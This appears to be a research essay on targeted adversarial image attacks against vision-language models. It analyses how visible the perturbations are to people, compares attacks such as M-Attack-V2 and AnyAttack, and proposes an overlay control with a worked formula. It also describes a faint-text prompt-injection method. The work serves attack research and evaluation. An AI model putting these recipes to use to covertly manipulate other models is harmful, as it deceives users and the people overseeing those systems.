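Consider light and dark stripes on a plain mid-grey background, with pixel values of 128 + 16 and 128 − 16. The light that a screen gives off is not proportional to the pixel value. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, a common standard, the luminance of a grey pixel with value v is:

L = (v / 255)^2.2

The light stripes have a value of 144 and give off 28.4% of the screen's full luminance. The dark stripes have a value of 112 and give off 16.4%. The usual measure of contrast for stripes is the difference between the two luminances divided by their sum:

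C = (28.4 − 16.4) / (28.4 + 16.4) ≈ 27%

The same calculation for smaller changes gives:

| Change around mid-grey | Luminance contrast |
|---|---|
| ±16 | 27% |
| ±8 | 14% |
| ±4 | 7% |
| ±1 | 1.7% |

In textbook measurements, people with normal sight can detect stripes with a contrast of 1% or less under good conditions. They are most sensitive when about three to five pairs of stripes fit into one degree of the visual field. On an ordinary monitor at arm's length, one degree covers about 40 pixels, so the easiest stripes to see are four to seven pixels wide. At that width, stripes of ±16 have at least 27 times the contrast people need to see them, and even stripes of ±1 may be just visible. Much finer stripes need far more contrast, and beyond a certain fineness people can't see them at all.

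A faint drawing within a budget of 16 could therefore be plainly visible. Real perturbations are usually less visible than these stripes because they spread their changes over patterns of many sizes, and only some of those changes belong to a recognisable shape.

The contrast also depends on the original pixel value and on which colour channels change. Stripes of ±16 have a contrast of about 73% around a dark value of 40, but only about 16% around a bright value of 220. In a lit room, reflections from the screen reduce the contrast of the dark stripes. Blue contributes only about 7% of the luminance of a grey pixel, so stripes of ±16 in the blue value alone have a luminance contrast of about 2%, though people may also notice the change in hue.

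Texture hides faint patterns, an effect that vision researchers call masking. A pattern needs more contrast to be noticed on grass than on a blank wall, because the viewer has to distinguish it from the contrast already in the grass. Masking is strongest when the texture and the pattern have similar sizes and orientations, so blades of grass can hide thin lines better than a broad dark shape.

This fits a failure that Yao and colleagues describe, in which a smooth source image made the perturbation more noticeable. They add that their attack is hard to hide on mostly blank images.

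If models also read perturbations as faint pictures, they might detect the target more easily on a smooth source image. Zhao and colleagues tested V2 on chest X-rays, aerial photographs and ordinary photographs. Its success rate on Claude 3.7 was 83% for the X-rays and 73% for the aerial photographs, compared with 67% for ordinary photographs in a separate experiment. The rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were above 90% for all three kinds of image, which left little room for improvement.

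The Claude result is consistent with the picture explanation, but an X-ray also has fewer recognisable objects to compete with the target, which would help a hidden pattern as much as a drawing. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that X-rays and aerial images give a model fewer familiar cues.

### How often people notice the changes

Zhao and colleagues ran two studies of whether people notice perturbations. In one, participants saw 25 images altered by V2 and 25 unaltered ones, in random order, and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They averaged the results over ten groups of participants.

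| | Budget 16 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that people called perturbed | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean images that people called clean | 98% | 93.1% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that viewers judged 58% of the perturbed images to be clean at a budget of 16. But the viewers almost never called a clean image perturbed, so they seem to have flagged an image only when they were fairly sure. A more suspicious group with the same eyesight would have flagged more images, both clean and perturbed.

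Signal detection theory separates a viewer's ability to tell two things apart from the viewer's readiness to say "yes". The measure of ability is called d′:

d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0. A viewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The two budgets give:

- budget 16: z(42%) − z(2%) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85
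- budget 8: z(27.4%) − z(6.9%) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88

People therefore did far better than chance at both budgets. Under the theory's usual assumptions, these viewers, shown an altered image beside a clean one, would pick out the altered image about 90% of the time at a budget of 16 and 73% at 8. The d′ at 16 is imprecise because it depends on very few mistakes, and the spread between groups is consistent with values from about 1.6 to 2.5.

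The other study compared four attacks at a budget of 16. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 were perturbed, but the researchers told them that exactly half were and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. People chose 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 32% of V2's and 30% of M-Attack's.

These percentages rank the attacks, but they are not detection rates. Each participant had to choose half the images, so the four rates had to average 50%. If the researchers had replaced AnyAttack with a subtler attack, the rates for the others would have risen, even though their images were unchanged. The small difference between M-Attack and V2 is well within the variation between participants.

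The ranking is still useful because all four attacks had the same budget. The table below shows it with the average change per value and the LPIPS score, which estimates how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network. A higher score means a larger difference. The LPIPS scores come from Yao and colleagues, who ran the attacks themselves.

| Attack | Average change per value | LPIPS | Chosen as perturbed | Success on GPT-6 Astra |
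|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14 | 0.478 | 84% | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 15 | 0.243 | 54% | 11% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 10 | not tested | 32% | 60% |
| M-Attack | 8 | 0.209 | 30% | 40% |

SSA-CWA made the largest changes on average, but people chose AnyAttack's images much more often, probably because AnyAttack's perturbations contain template-like shapes. LPIPS ranked the three attacks it covers in the same order as people did, but three attacks are too few to show that the two rankings generally agree.

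The more noticeable attacks were not more successful either. The two that people noticed least fooled GPT-6 Astra most often. This counts against a simple version of the picture explanation, in which the best attack draws the boldest picture. It counts less against a version in which a good attack fits the target into the photograph, for example by reshaping existing edges.

A larger survey, in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. People missed most of the smallest perturbations but spotted most of those at a budget of 4 and over 80% at 8.

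That is about three times the rate for V2 at the same budget, but differences between the surveys probably explain much of the gap. Participants in the bird survey saw labelled examples beforehand and could compare several versions of the same photograph. Four in five of the images had been altered, compared with half in the other survey, which may have made people more willing to say an image had been altered. The attacks in the bird survey were also designed only to make a bird classifier fail, so there was no particular target to draw, but people still noticed them.

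None of these studies asked anyone to name the target.

### Shapes in the images at their real strength

Most published pictures of target-like shapes show magnified perturbations, but *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes shapes in the altered images themselves. In one example, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack (a relative of M-Attack that also matches small patches of the image) left recognisable outlines of fruit from the target on a photograph of a green leaf. In another, M-Attack left word-shaped marks in a sky. The paper's own attack, also called VEAttack, left only faint noise with no apparent meaning.

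The fruit outlines support the picture explanation because they show that some perturbations depict part of the target clearly enough to see without magnification. The leaf and the sky are also smooth backgrounds, where we would expect faint shapes to stand out. But Mei and colleagues knew what the targets were, and their examples don't show how often such shapes appear or whether the attacks failed without them.

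VEAttack's cleaner images do not show that a targeted, transferable attack can work without drawing its target. VEAttack has no target and is optimized only to move the encoder's output away from the output for the original image. It also computes the perturbation on the victim's own image encoder, so the perturbation doesn't need to transfer in the way that M-Attack's does.

The comparison also used unequal pixel budgets. Across 500 images, the average overall size of the perturbation was 4.4 for VEAttack and 15.3 for M-Attack, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, that means each value typically changed by about 3 levels for VEAttack and 10 for M-Attack, which suggests budgets of 4 and 16.

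Mei and colleagues add that VEAttack moved the features of one CLIP encoder further from their original values than M-Attack did, despite making smaller changes to the image. However, this compares a white-box attack with a transferred one, because VEAttack's default setting optimises against that type of encoder, while M-Attack's surrogates are other versions of CLIP.

When they tested transfer to models with other kinds of encoder, Mei and colleagues raised VEAttack's budget to 16. They scored the victims' captions by how well they matched captions written by people:

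| Victim | Unaltered images | Perturbations from ordinary CLIP | Perturbations from adversarially trained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

Perturbations from ordinary CLIP hardly affected two of the three victims, even at the larger budget. Those from the adversarially trained encoder did much more damage, as in the earlier experiments with classifiers and LLaVA. Mei and colleagues suggest that an adversarially trained encoder forces the attack to make larger changes to the image's meaning. They did not ask people to look at both sets of images, which could have shown whether the more transferable attack was also more visible.

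### A faint copy of the target as a control

An overlay control measures how much a plain copy of the target can achieve within the same budget. For a source value x and a target value t, the change is:

δ = λ(t − x), cut back to the range from −ε to +ε

The number λ sets how far each value moves towards the target. Take a pixel whose red, green and blue values are 200, 150 and 90 in the source and 60, 170 and 240 in the target. With λ = 0.2 and a budget of 16, the calculation is:

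| | Source | Target | λ(t − x) | After the limit | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 60 | −28 | −16 | 184 |
| Green | 150 | 170 | +4 | +4 | 154 |
| Blue | 90 | 240 | +30 | +16 | 106 |

The pixel moves from orange-brown towards the target's blue but remains brownish. Doing this for every pixel takes no surrogate model and no optimisation.

When λ is at most 16/255, or about 0.06, no change can exceed the budget, and the result is an ordinary double exposure with at most 6% of the target. Larger values strengthen the copy but flatten its shading, because more of the changes hit the limit. At λ = 1, every pixel value moves as close to the target's as the budget allows, but another image within the budget may look more like the target. A fair test would try several values of λ and choose among them using the surrogates, since the optimised attack also uses them.

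This formula also weakens the source, because t − x subtracts some of the original photograph. To separate the two effects, one version could add the target's light and dark areas without subtracting the source, and another could fade the source towards grey without adding the target.

No published study appears to have run this control on a vision-language model. The nearest equivalent is in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), which describes a way to write faint words into an image without optimising against a model. The method searches for areas of fairly uniform colour, then shifts the red, green and blue values of every pixel in the lettering by the full budget. It can also repeat the text in several places.

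The paper shows an example at a budget of 8 and describes the words as very hard to notice. On plain mid-grey, lettering that differs from its surroundings by 8 has a contrast of about 7%, well above what people need to read it if the letters are large enough. So people may miss the words mainly because they don't know where to look. The method shows how easily a drawing can fit within a small budget, but words are a special case because many vision-language models have learned to follow written text.

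*Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) used an online editing tool to add a faint transparent region to an image by hand. Google's image recognition service misclassified the image when the region's setting was 4% but not when it was 3%. This shows only that a commercial system can be sensitive to a faint, unoptimised change, because the region was not a copy of a target and the method had no pixel budget.

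An overlay could also serve as a starting point for an optimised attack. Shahgir and colleagues trained a generator called SPARK to produce a starting perturbation from the source image and the target's embeddings. Across six open models, starting from SPARK's perturbation instead of random noise raised average success by 15.3 percentage points for M-Attack-V2 and by 11.4 and 7.4 points for two other recent attacks.

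Starting an attack from a faint copy of the target would take much less computation than using a trained generator. If the copy improved the attack about as much as SPARK does, SPARK may mostly have learned to sketch the target. If the copy brought no improvement, SPARK's perturbations must contain something more useful to the surrogates than a plain copy.

Used as the only control, the overlay would be most informative if it worked. If it fooled GPT-6 Astra in 50% of cases, close to V2's 60%, depiction would be enough to explain most of V2's success, and the ranking of attacks at a budget of 16 would largely reflect how well each one depicts the target. The evidence would be stronger if the overlay also worked best on the models that V2 fools most easily, such as Grok 4.7.

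The overlay would count as working only if it did clearly better than AttackVLM, which succeeds on the same models in at most 5% of cases. If it didn't, hidden patterns would become more plausible, but this wouldn't rule out the picture explanation, because an optimiser may produce a much better picture than simple blending does, as it did in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment with people.

One way to reduce this problem is to match the two kinds of image on how well people can recognise the target. The researcher would adjust the overlay until viewers named its target as often as they did for the optimised images, even if this required a larger pixel budget. If the optimised images still fooled models far more often, legibility to people could not explain the difference.

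If the overlay attack succeeds, a scrambled overlay would help explain why. Shuffling small blocks of the target before adding it would keep much of its colour and texture but destroy its overall shape. If the scrambled version worked as well as the intact one, the victim model would be responding to texture rather than to a picture of the whole object.

When an attack fails, asking the model whether the image also contains a faint bicycle would help to interpret the result. If the model describes the source as usual but answers "yes" to this question, it has detected the bicycle and correctly treated it as a minor part of the image. The researcher would need to ask the same question about unaltered images, in case the model tends to answer "yes" regardless.

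### Other ways to rank attacks

Perceptual distances such as LPIPS are the most convenient alternative to a pixel budget, because a computer can calculate them. Yao and colleagues argue that the pixel budget is a poor guide to visibility, and they compared two versions of their diffusion attack at similar LPIPS scores. The version that spread the perturbation over many denoising steps fooled GPT-5 in 78.6% of cases, compared with 57.2% for the version that added it all near the start. Given the similar scores, a larger visible change is unlikely to explain the difference.

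The apparent difference in quality can depend on the measure, however. Yao and colleagues also used BRISQUE, which scores an image for distortions such as noise without comparing it with the original. Their attack scored 22 and M-Attack scored 48, where lower is better. This suggests a large difference in quality, but their LPIPS scores of 0.192 and 0.209 suggest hardly any.

LPIPS also has a weakness for studying why attacks transfer, because it relies on the features of a neural network, which may respond to patterns that people can't see. Matching two attacks on LPIPS could therefore match them partly on the hidden patterns that the comparison is supposed to test. Distances like LPIPS also don't measure whether a change looks like the target, so a clear drawing of the target and meaningless static can get the same score.

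Asking people to name the target would measure that more directly. The viewers should not know the target or which attack produced the image, and they should answer in their own words. Researchers could then score the answers with the same judge and threshold they use for the models. Showing viewers unaltered images as well would measure how often an answer matches the target by chance.

Papers could then report success alongside recognisability. Suppose attack A fools a model on 60 of 100 images, and viewers can name the target in 45 of those 60. Attack B fools the model on 40 images, and viewers can name the target in 5 of those. A has the higher success rate, but B has 35 successes in which viewers can't name the target, compared with 15 for A. If the aim is to find weaknesses that models have and people lack, B is the more interesting attack.

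Spreading the budget more cleverly may not be enough. Yang and colleagues set different limits for different parts of an image, which could in principle keep large changes away from places where people would notice them. They report that their attack adds only noise, while a rival method makes the altered image look like the target. This comparison also needs a naming test, because a fresh viewer might still be able to name something in an image that looks merely noisy to its makers.

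Pixel budgets have advantages. Anyone can check one by subtracting the source from the altered image and finding the largest difference. The answer doesn't depend on the screen, the lighting or the viewer's eyesight, and researchers can compare new results with those from years ago. Naming tests are slower and more expensive, and perceptual distances may change when someone updates the network that computes them. A pixel budget is also a natural way to measure how sensitive a model is, because a model receives exact pixel values rather than light from a screen.

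The visibility of a perturbation matters less when no person looks at the image, such as when an AI agent processes thousands of product photographs. But an attacker then often has little reason to keep to a pixel budget, and could simply replace the photograph with the target. In that case, a budget mainly keeps the task difficult and the results comparable. Visibility matters again in some of the protective uses that Shahgir and colleagues mention, such as altering personal photographs so that AI systems can't recognise the people in them, because the owners presumably wouldn't want a faint picture of something else across their faces.
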